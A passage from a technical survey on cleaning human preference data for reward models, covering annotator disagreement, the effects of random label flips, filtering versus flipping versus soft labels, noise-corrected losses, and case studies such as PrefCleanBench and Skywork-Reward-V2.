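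Hidden context is anything that affects the labels without appearing in the reward model's input. One way to detect it is to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores, then calculate what share of the variation comes from the responses themselves. On Anthropic's data, this share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. It fell to 0.53 for a model trained on both sets without being told which instructions each label followed. The measure works on whole datasets, but it can't separate error from disagreement, because random mistakes also count as hidden context.

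Later work has found hidden context among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses using the same criteria. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to suicide and self-harm. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. With only three raters, the study can't show how common each view is, but it shows that training and clear criteria don't always produce agreement.

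*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that, besides being a mistake or a minority view, a label may come from an annotator who has no preference and answers because the form requires it.

### Telling an error from a disagreement

The votes alone often can't show which of these explanations is right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, notes that a 2–1 split among three annotators could mean that one person misread the text or has a different standard.

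Asking people to recheck their labels is more informative. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Much of the original disagreement was therefore probably due to oversight, although people also change their answers in a discussion to be polite or to finish sooner.

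A developer can separate labeling errors from real disagreement with little extra work by showing each annotator the strongest reason for the other choice. Annotators who missed a bug or a false claim will usually change their vote, in which case the original label was an error. If they understand the reason and still prefer their own choice, the disagreement is real. If they give different answers to the same pair a week apart and can't explain either, they probably have no stable preference. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference were asked to justify each vote in one or two sentences, so a developer can sort many of the pairs without contacting them again.

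### What filtering removes

Many developers drop pairs without a consensus. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples for this reason. That makes sense for a test set, where each pair needs a defensible answer, but in training data it has drawbacks that agreement figures don't show.

Removing pairs with doubtful labels changes the mix of prompts. If a developer removed every pair in Anthropic's data on which fewer than four of the eight committee models agreed with the label, the data would lose 39% of its harmlessness pairs but only 21% of its helpfulness pairs. Based on the published percentages, the share of harmlessness pairs would fall from about 27% to 22%. The prompts removed are often those where people disagree about when and how to refuse. In mental health, many of the pairs about suicide would be removed.

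Users will still send prompts like those filtered out, and the reward model will score the responses using what it learned from uncontested pairs. Because filtering removed the evidence of disagreement, the model may score one kind of answer much higher than another on questions where people were divided.

Pairs with conflicting labels can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 25% of cases. One of their distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each response, did so in 13% of cases when they used a cautious score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs was about 2 points lower than the standard model's. Harmful answers tend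 to be good by the helpfulness labels and bad by the harmlessness labels, so their predicted scores vary widely. Deleting the pairs where the two goals conflict would have left less data for learning that range.

Keeping the contested pairs doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can account for diversity and still select one acceptable answer as the target. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should at least keep and publish each annotator's label, so that others can study the disagreement or train models that represent it. In a file that stores only the final label, the votes −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3 look the same as five votes of 2.

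## Removing, flipping or softening doubtful labels

A developer who has flagged a doubtful label can remove the pair, flip the label, or replace it with a soft label. The developer can also leave the data unchanged and adjust the loss to allow for errors. These treatments affect the reward model's scores differently, and some can do more harm than the errors.

### How random errors change the scores

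Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, but random mistakes flip 20% of the labels. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If one response is preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the labels favor that response only 74% of the time. The reward model then learns a score gap of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, instead of the true gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. In general, a flip rate of ε turns a preference of p into ε + (1 − 2ε) · p. If ε is below 50%, the result stays on the same side of 50% as p, so given enough data, random flips don't change which response scores higher.

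They do change the distances between scores, and they shrink large gaps the most:

| Annotators who prefer A | True gap | Gap with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

At a 20% flip rate, the reward gap between two responses cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the rewards barely distinguish a strong preference from a nearly unanimous one.

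Flips also make each label less informative. At a flip rate of ε, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect a slight preference. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A large dataset can make up for moderate noise, but the number of labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%.

Older experiments fit this pattern. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their confidence fell much more clearly, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high even when the gap between the scores shrinks a lot.

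The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because they are percentages of the best accuracy, and guessing also achieves part of that. If a model is right 70% of the time with clean labels, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, keeps 71% of the best accuracy. The lowest figure, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's pairs, would then mean an accuracy of 55%.

Shen and colleagues also found that noise can make a reward model look better calibrated. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels lowered the calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had probably been overconfident, and the noise shrank its margins. A lower calibration error therefore doesn't prove that the data is cleaner.

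### How filtering changes the scores

Removing labels instead widens margins. Suppose 100 similar pairs contrast a brief answer with a detailed one, and annotators prefer the brief answer in 70 of them. A reference model that has learned the majority view scores the brief answer higher every time, so its scores contradict the other 30 labels. If the developer removes those 30, the share of labels favoring the brief answer rises from 70% to 100%.

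The best margin for these pairs was 0.85, but with the 30 labels removed it has no upper limit. The margin the model learns then depends on the length of training and other settings, not on how many people preferred the detailed answer. Flipping the 30 labels has the same effect.

The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning because, in theory, training against a reward model multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty. If β is 0.5 and both answers are equally likely at first, a gap of 0.85 makes the brief answer 5.4 times as likely as the detailed one, while a gap of 4 makes it about 3,000 times as likely. With the larger gap, the language model would almost never give the answer that 30% of people prefer.

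Some contradictory labels are mistakes. In the first example, 26 of every 100 labels favour B: 18 are flipped labels from people who prefer A, and 8 come from people who prefer B. Removing only the 18 would bring A's share back to 90%, but a filter that removes all 26 also removes the correct labels from people who prefer B.

How many contradictory labels are mistakes depends on how one-sided the true preference is. If random mistakes flip 10% of all labels, the shares are as follows:

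| People who share the majority view | Contradictory labels that are mistakes |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

A filter does the most damage on close questions, where most contradictory labels are genuine. It is safer to act only on labels that the reference model strongly contradicts. In this example, flipping a contradictory label is more likely to correct a mistake than to create one only when more than 90% of people share the majority view, which means a true gap above 2.20.

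### Why it matters where the errors are

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested filtering against different kinds of noise. They used DPO to train small language models to summarise posts and to hold helpful conversations. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, which let them control exactly how many labels were wrong.

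They produced label errors in three ways. Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the true difference in score and a larger γ means more mistakes. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before the scores are compared. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, most mistakes occur on pairs with close scores.

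All three did similar harm at the same error rate. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Stronger regularization, through a larger β or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), generally didn't help.

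Filtering helped with stochastic and Gaussian noise but not with uniform noise. The filter kept a pair only if σ(gap) exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of at least 1.39, removed over half the pairs. When errors fell mostly on close pairs, it still improved results at every noise rate. With γ = 1, a label is wrong 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2 but only 5% of the time when it is 3, so removing close pairs removes many errors. Uniform noise makes labels wrong just as often when the gap is wide, so the filter shrank the dataset without lowering its error rate. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that results got worse for every kind of noise.

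A different filter could have found the uniform errors. This one used the size of the gap but apparently didn't check whether the label agreed with it, since a threshold of 0.5 removed nothing. Comparing each label with the true scores would have exposed every flip. Real developers don't have true scores, so they would find fewer errors of either kind.

With γ = 1, stochastic noise is the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels are exactly those a standard reward model expects. Under the definition of noise that Gao, Alon and Metzler use, however, between 20 and 25% of the summary labels and almost 30% of the conversation labels would be wrong. Removing the close pairs improved the win rate, but the win rate counts only which response scores higher, so it can't show whether the filtered data exaggerated people's preferences.

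### Smoothing and noise-corrected losses

Label smoothing keeps every pair but makes its label less certain. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues use this loss for a pair with margin m:

loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(m) − α · log σ(−m)

With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 90%, at a margin of 2.20. Training pushes larger margins back down. This is useful for easy pairs and for filtered data, where nothing else limits the margin.

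Smoothing does much less to reduce the effect of a wrong label. For the pair about studying for a test, it lowers the factor in the gradient only from 0.997 to 0.897, so the gradient still pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

Random errors shrink the gaps, and smoothing every label shrinks them further. Its effect is the average effect of flipping a share α of the labels at random. With α = 0.1, a preference of 70% becomes a target of 66%.

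A noise-corrected loss does the reverse and tries to undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a version for DPO in 2024, called rDPO. Let ℓ(m) be the ordinary loss, −log σ(m), and let ε be the flip rate. The corrected loss is

( (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

A flipped label swaps m and −m in this expression. When the loss is averaged over correct and flipped labels, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the correct label. In the first example, the correction recovers the true 90% from the observed 74%, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

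Dividing by 1 − 2ε causes trouble when the flip rate ε is close to 50%. The weights on the two terms are 3 and −2 at a flip rate of 40%, and 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%. Any chance imbalance in the labels then has a very large effect on the scores. At 50% the formula divides by zero, and no correction could work because the labels contain no information.

The developer also has to know the flip rate. If it is 20% but the developer assumes 25%, the 74% becomes 98% and the gap grows from 2.20 to 3.89. Assuming 30% gives an impossible 110%, and the gap grows without limit. Estimates for Anthropic's data range from 7% to 39%, which is far too wide for this purpose. The formula also assumes that errors are equally common on all pairs, but annotators probably make more on close ones.

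For the 100 pairs with a 70 to 30 split, the treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Effective share for the brief answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the labels | 70% | 0.85 |
| Remove the 30 contradictory labels | 100% | No limit |
| Flip them | 100% | No limit |
| Replace them with soft labels of 0.5 | 85% | 1.73 |
| Smooth every label with α = 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 |
| Use the corrected loss with ε = 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |

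The first row is right if all the labels are genuine, and the last row is right if random mistakes have flipped 10% of them. The split alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, the benchmark that Yeh and Li built to test their 13 cleaning methods. For each method and each of four datasets, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. A reward model that played no part in the cleaning scored the finished model's responses. These are the average scores for methods that can either remove pairs or flip labels:

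| How the method flags a label | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six disagree | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six disagree | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
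| GPT-4o disagrees | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Low margin in models trained on the same data | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Low margin in models trained on the same data | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, including those for one more method that has both a removal and a flipping version. But cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

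The ranking is less clear on a second measure, in which GPT-4o compared each model's responses to 200 prompts with those of the model trained on the original data. Majority-vote removal won or tied 65 to 77% of the time, but it was the best method only on HelpSteer2. Keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts, which involves no attempt to find wrong labels, did better on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Ties count in favour of the cleaned data, so a rate somewhat above 50% doesn't necessarily mean an improvement.

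One result suggests that the figures are noisy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the label cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing every pair on which most of the models disagreed with the label, which included those pairs and many more, raised the score to 8.48. The labels alone can't easily explain both changes, and an unstable training run seems at least as likely a cause.

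Yeh and Li looked at examples to find out why flipping did worse. Among 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote flagged, many had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping can't fix a bad prompt or help when both responses are harmful, and it can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

The majority vote may also have an advantage over a single judge when both responses are bad. GPT-4o has to score one of them higher, so it agrees with about half of these labels by chance. Six reward models often split their votes, so the majority vote removes more of these pairs.

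Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30% of pairs works best, based on the two methods that let the developer set the share. But on UltraFeedback, removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins lowered the score from 4.11 without cleaning to 3.99, and the score fell steadily to 3.73 as the share rose to 40%.

Majority-vote removal raised the average score in 30 of 32 tests across DPO and seven other training methods. With four other base models, it helped in all eight tests on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Whether cleaning is worthwhile evidently depends on the dataset.

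One of the alternatives was rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels. On the uncleaned data it scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's, and removing pairs still improved its results. rDPO was therefore no substitute for cleaning here, though a different assumed flip rate might have worked better.

### Where flipping helped

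Wang and colleagues got better results from flipping. When they flipped the labels of the 20% of Anthropic's pairs with the lowest preference strength, reward models trained on these pairs became much more accurate. This is weak evidence, because selecting pairs that contradict the rest of the data almost guarantees such a result.

The main experiment used the full training set to compare an ordinary reward model with four variants. One flipped the doubtful labels, one used adaptive margins, and one did both. The fourth combined adaptive margins with smoothing for pairs with negative preference strength.

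An adaptive margin changes the loss to

−log σ( m − μ )

where μ is the pair's preference strength. (The published formula has μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably a misprint.) When μ is large, the model has to separate the two responses further before the loss becomes small. When μ is negative, the loss demands less. At a margin of −5.86, the pair about studying would push with a factor of 0.5 in place of 0.997.

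The ordinary model and the one with only adaptive margins did best on the original validation labels. Their accuracy peaked at about 4,500 training steps and then fell. It also fluctuated on two other test sets, one labeled by GPT-4 and one limited to pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. The three variants with flipping or smoothing were more stable on all the sets and better overall. This fits the idea that the ordinary model had learned to reproduce annotators' mistakes, which also appear in the original validation labels.

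In reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the language model's drift rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but steadily with flipping or smoothing. GPT-4 judged all four variants clearly better than the ordinary method on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

These results are compatible with PrefCleanBench, partly because Wang and colleagues compared flipping mainly with doing nothing, not with removal. They also warn that flipping and smoothing work only if the developer can identify the noisy labels accurately. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels with the lowest preference strength, so most flips at that extreme were probably right. With a less accurate detector, flipping can add more errors than it fixes. If only 41% of the flagged labels are wrong, as with the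 language-model judge described earlier, flipping them all makes 59% wrong.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. Yeh and Li tested almost the same detector on the same Anthropic data, and flipping lowered the score from 6.00 to 5.25. The type of training probably matters too. In their experiments, the language model first learned to imitate the chosen responses. Flipping a label makes the model imitate a response that an annotator rejected, and removing a pair of bad responses keeps it from imitating either. A reward model only learns to score one response above the other, so it may gain less from removal and lose less from flipping.

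Soft labels unexpectedly helped on the 10% of pairs with the highest preference strength. They kept the training loss on those pairs from collapsing to zero, and the reward model became more accurate on other pairs. They made almost no difference on pairs with a strength near zero, because a margin near zero already gives a probability of about 50%, leaving no excess confidence for smoothing to remove.

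### The dispute over close pairs

Even if a close pair has a correct label, it isn't clear that training on it helps. Some researchers recommend removing close pairs, while others recommend training almost entirely on them.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for large differences. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's pairs, used it to measure the score difference within each pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences. They then used each one in reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows win rates for the best-performing share of the data:

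| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best share of large-difference pairs was 40 to 60%, depending on the model. Choosing this share after seeing the results makes the method look better, but the random subsets had the same advantage and still did 6 to 9 points worse.

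Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It compares the loss on a single label with the average loss over many annotators. For one pair, the squared difference is (1 − p)² · m², where p is the probability that annotators prefer the chosen response and m is the margin. This is small when p is close to 1, the case they emphasise, but it is also zero when m is zero. The formula therefore doesn't show that the closest pairs are the worst.

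The filtered reward models were also no more accurate on test pairs than the others, only more confident. Lin and colleagues count this added confidence as an improvement. Removing close pairs would raise confidence whether or not the model improved, so the win rates are stronger evidence.

DPO studies have reached both conclusions. *Less is More* (2025) selects pairs with large margins to counter noise and combines several margin estimates because any one reward model can be wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues also favour easy pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). They trained models on half the data, measured the loss on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. They then trained on the 50% of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss, starting with the easiest pairs.

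This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests, from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama 3 model. Flipping suspicious labels gained less than 1 point, and smoothing made almost no difference to one model and slightly hurt the other. In another experiment, the share of the data that worked best rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

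Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that hard pairs are mostly not mislabelled but too difficult for the model. The effect of model size supports this conclusion. The fact that flipping the labels of hard pairs didn't help is weaker evidence than it seems, because if half of those labels are wrong, flipping them all still leaves half wrong. Different models also learned the same pairs late, but wrongly labelled pairs would be hard for every model too. They acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, perhaps because of a bias in the data.

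On the other side, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the hardest 10%. They measured margins with a language model that had already been through DPO and kept the pairs with the smallest ones. A small margin produces a larger gradient, they argue, so the model learns more from the pair. They tested this on reward models with 2 billion parameters, using RewardBench:

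| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.1% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| Skywork | 78.1% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| RLHFlow | 75.6% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

The small-margin pairs beat a random sample of the same size on all four datasets, but the full data was better on three. The largest loss was in reasoning on Skywork, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the small-margin pairs. The random sample did nearly as badly there (63.4%), so the main problem was probably too little data.

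For DPO, the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins beat the full data or came within 0.03 points of it in length-adjusted win rate on all four datasets. On Skywork, even a random 10% scored 19.6%, against 18.1% for the full set. Part of the apparent benefit of choosing small-margin pairs for DPO may therefore come from training on less data.

The gradient argument also doesn't cover negative margins, which Qi and colleagues set aside in their theory because well-labelled data shouldn't contain them. But their method selects pairs with the lowest margins first, so it starts with any negative ones. These pairs have the largest gradients, but they are also the most likely to have wrong labels.

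In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty. They treated the scores of an "oracle" reward model as correct, so that selection errors wouldn't cause easy pairs to be classed as hard. They tested reward models, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt). Training on easier pairs consistently worked better than training on harder ones, especially with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy.

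This is the best evidence so far that easy pairs are more useful in general, but developers don't have an oracle in practice. A pair may be easy for an ordinary reward model because the chosen response is longer or better formatted. Keeping only such pairs would strengthen the model's reliance on the shortcuts that balancing the responses is meant to remove.

Much of the dispute comes from what researchers count as hard:

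| Study | Measure of difficulty | Where a strongly contradicted label ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Size of the score difference, whatever the label | Among the easy pairs, which they keep |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Loss of models trained on other pairs | Among the hard pairs, which they remove |
| Qi and colleagues | Margin, including negative values | Among the hard pairs, which they keep |

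A low margin can mean a wrong label, two equally good responses, or a real but subtle difference. Removing a mislabelled pair is probably right, and removing a tied pair does little harm. But removing pairs with subtle differences takes away the examples a reward model needs to learn to find a small bug or factual error. On crowd-labelled conversations, a low margin probably means a wrong label or a tie. If someone has run the code or checked the facts, a subtle difference is more likely, and the pair is worth keeping even if a small model can't learn from it yet.

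### Choosing a treatment

Flipping a label needs the most evidence, because it marks the rejected response as the better one. A failed test, a checked fact or a second annotator can provide that evidence. Agreement among several strong models may sometimes be enough, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports gains from flipped pairs. If the only evidence is a negative margin from a model trained on the same data, removing the pair is safer.

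Removal also suits pairs with a meaningless prompt or two bad responses. When annotators simply disagree, a soft label, such as 0.6 for three votes out of five, keeps more information.

A cautious developer can check labels that only a model has flagged by starting with the most strongly contradicted ones and having people review a sample. If 84% of the sample is wrong, removing the whole group makes sense. If about half is wrong, the labels contain little information, and removing them helps little. If less than that is wrong, most of the labels are correct and should stay.

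Filtering usually makes the reward model more confident than people's choices justify. Dividing all its scores by a constant, chosen to fit a set of unfiltered labels, can correct its average confidence, but can't restore the difference between a 70 to 30 preference and a 99 to 1 preference if the filter has turned both into 100 to 0.

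## Putting the steps in order and testing the result

A filter for ties or doubtful labels also changes the mix of prompts and the balance between chosen and rejected responses, because it removes more pairs of some kinds than of others. An invented dataset of 10,000 pairs illustrates how large the effect can be. The developer first drops ties, then drops some of the remaining pairs because their labels are doubtful.

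| Kind of prompt | Pairs at the start | Ties dropped | Doubtful labels dropped | Pairs left | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 5,000 | 20% | 25% | 3,000 | 50% | 42.0% |
| Closed-ended | 2,000 | 10% | 10% | 1,620 | 20% | 22.7% |
| Reasoning | 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 1,805 | 20% | 25.3% |
| Safety | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 720 | 10% | 10.1% |

Open-ended prompts fall from half of the dataset to 42%, and reasoning rises from 20% to 25% without a single new reasoning pair.

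The share of safety prompts hardly changes, but the balance between refusals and answers within them can. Suppose refusing was right in 500 of the safety pairs and answering in the other 500. Annotators tend to disagree about borderline requests, so the filters might leave 450 pairs where refusing was right and only 270 where answering was. Refusals would then win 62.5% of the safety pairs. A reward model whose score depended only on whether a response refuses would score refusals 0.51 higher than answers.

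### Why balance has to come last as well as first

The same filters can undo length balancing. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 2,400 (60%) of the 4,000 open-ended pairs left after ties are removed. The model used to find doubtful labels is biased towards long responses, so it flags 15% of those 2,400 pairs and 40% of the other 1,600. That makes 360 + 640 = 1,000 pairs, the 25% in the table. Once they are removed, the chosen response is longer in 2,040 of the remaining 3,000 pairs, or 68%. A reward model that used only length would score the longer response 0.75 higher than the shorter one, up from 0.41 before the filter.

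Balancing the lengths before filtering doesn't prevent this. If the developer first cuts the data to 1,600 pairs of each kind, the same flagging rates leave 1,360 and 960, and the longer response wins 59% of the time. A second round of balancing leaves 960 of each, the same number as balancing only once, after the filter. Early balancing is still useful for the pairs that train the detector, which should then rely less on length.

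This suggests an order for the work. Developers should first remove duplicates, test prompts and leaks such as the stray marker in the Skywork data, because any model trained later could learn from them. They should then deal with ties, followed by doubtful labels. After each filter, they should recount the domains, the two kinds of safety prompt and the main features, but wait until the end to correct any imbalance.

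There are three ways to restore the original mix in the example:

- Cutting the other domains to fit the 3,000 open-ended pairs leaves 1,200 closed-ended, 1,200 reasoning and 600 safety pairs, so the dataset shrinks to 6,000.
- Weighting the loss keeps all 7,145 pairs. Open-ended pairs get a weight of 1.19 and reasoning pairs 0.79, but weights can't replace the variety that the filters removed.
- Collecting more at the start costs the most. To end up with 10,000 pairs in the original proportions, the developer needs about 8,330 open-ended, 2,470 closed-ended, 2,220 reasoning and 1,390 safety pairs, or 14,400 in total.

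### A filter that changed the mix

The first recipe in the DPO study *When Data is the Algorithm* kept a pair if the prompt was well written and not very easy, and if an independent reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. It then dropped the 25% of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses in four of the five datasets, and the lowest 80% in the fifth, which contains only code.

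This left 170,000 pairs. The share of reasoning prompts fell from 9.1% in TuluDPO, the source of most of the pairs, to 5.6%, and the share of information-seeking prompts fell from 38% to 31%. The study reports these shares twice with different figures, but both versions show the same shift. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse on instruction-following, code and competition mathematics with this mix than with TuluDPO.

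The researchers then put back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with slightly weaker prompts. The average over 14 benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 55.4 and then to 56.0. The last gain looks large for 3,000 pairs, but they weren't the only change. UltraFeedback's share of the mix fell from 9.2% to 4.4% in the same step, so over 8,000 of its pairs must have dropped out.

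The study also tested the filters separately on the pooled data:

| Training data | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Pool, reward filter only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Pool, prompt-quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Pool, prompt quality and task mix | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Pool, all of these | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Neither filter was enough by itself, although the reward filter helped when applied within each of the five original datasets. With the Llama model, for example, it raised TuluDPO's score from 54.0 to 54.9. A filter that works within one dataset can apparently fail on a pool of several, perhaps because it also changes how much each source contributes. The study reports one score per mix, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

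### A complete pipeline: Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines most of these steps on a very large scale. Its developers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on them, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They first removed duplicates and any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. The rest of the pipeline works as follows:

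1. A language model writes notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user wants, and how to judge the responses. Annotators use these notes to check a seed set, taken from an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. They must look up facts and have code run, and they may consult language models but make the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trains on labels from language models, and the developers test it on the human-checked labels.
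3. The developers search the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model gets wrong. Each error brings in up to eight new pairs. If the model ranks a pair correctly with probability p, the search brings in 8 · (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so 4 at 60% and 1 at 95%.
4. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in their instructions. Steps 2 to 4 run eight times and produce about a million pairs.
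5. For the remaining millions, the best reward model so far checks each label. Language models decide the cases where it disagrees. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provides another filter. A pair passes if its original label agrees with this model and also with either the first reward model or the language models.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. When annotators couldn't decide between two responses, they discarded the pair. They also prioritized objective questions with little controversy, so the dataset contains few ties and probably too few contested pairs. The developers acknowledge that it may miss minority preferences.

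### What the Skywork experiments show

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data brought no improvement. Curated data did much better. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on all the data collected up to each round:

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
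| Filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus flipped discards | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped discards | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Flipping the labels of discarded pairs added 4 points by round 8 when people had guided the filters, but made no clear difference when they hadn't, probably because the unguided filters were less accurate. People who checked a sample of the pairs flipped in the large-scale stage agreed with the flip 92% of the time. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, they agreed only 60% of the time, so four in ten flips would have made a label worse.

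In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the notes on each pair, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools.

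The evidence has several limits. The detailed experiments cover only one of the eight rounds, and the datasets they compare differ in size. The three groups of pairs in the annotation experiment had already given results up to 0.6 points apart, which is more than the 0.4-point gain from plain annotation. Full human curation gained 2.3 points in one experiment and 3.2 in the other, although the procedure seems to be the same in both. The version with flipped discards also has more pairs than the version without them, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. A protocol that requires annotators to check facts and run code also suits benchmarks with checkable answers.

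Still, the gap between filtering with and without human guidance grew to almost 5 points over eight rounds, which is hard to attribute to chance. The amount of data mattered less. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the early dataset), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### A fair comparison

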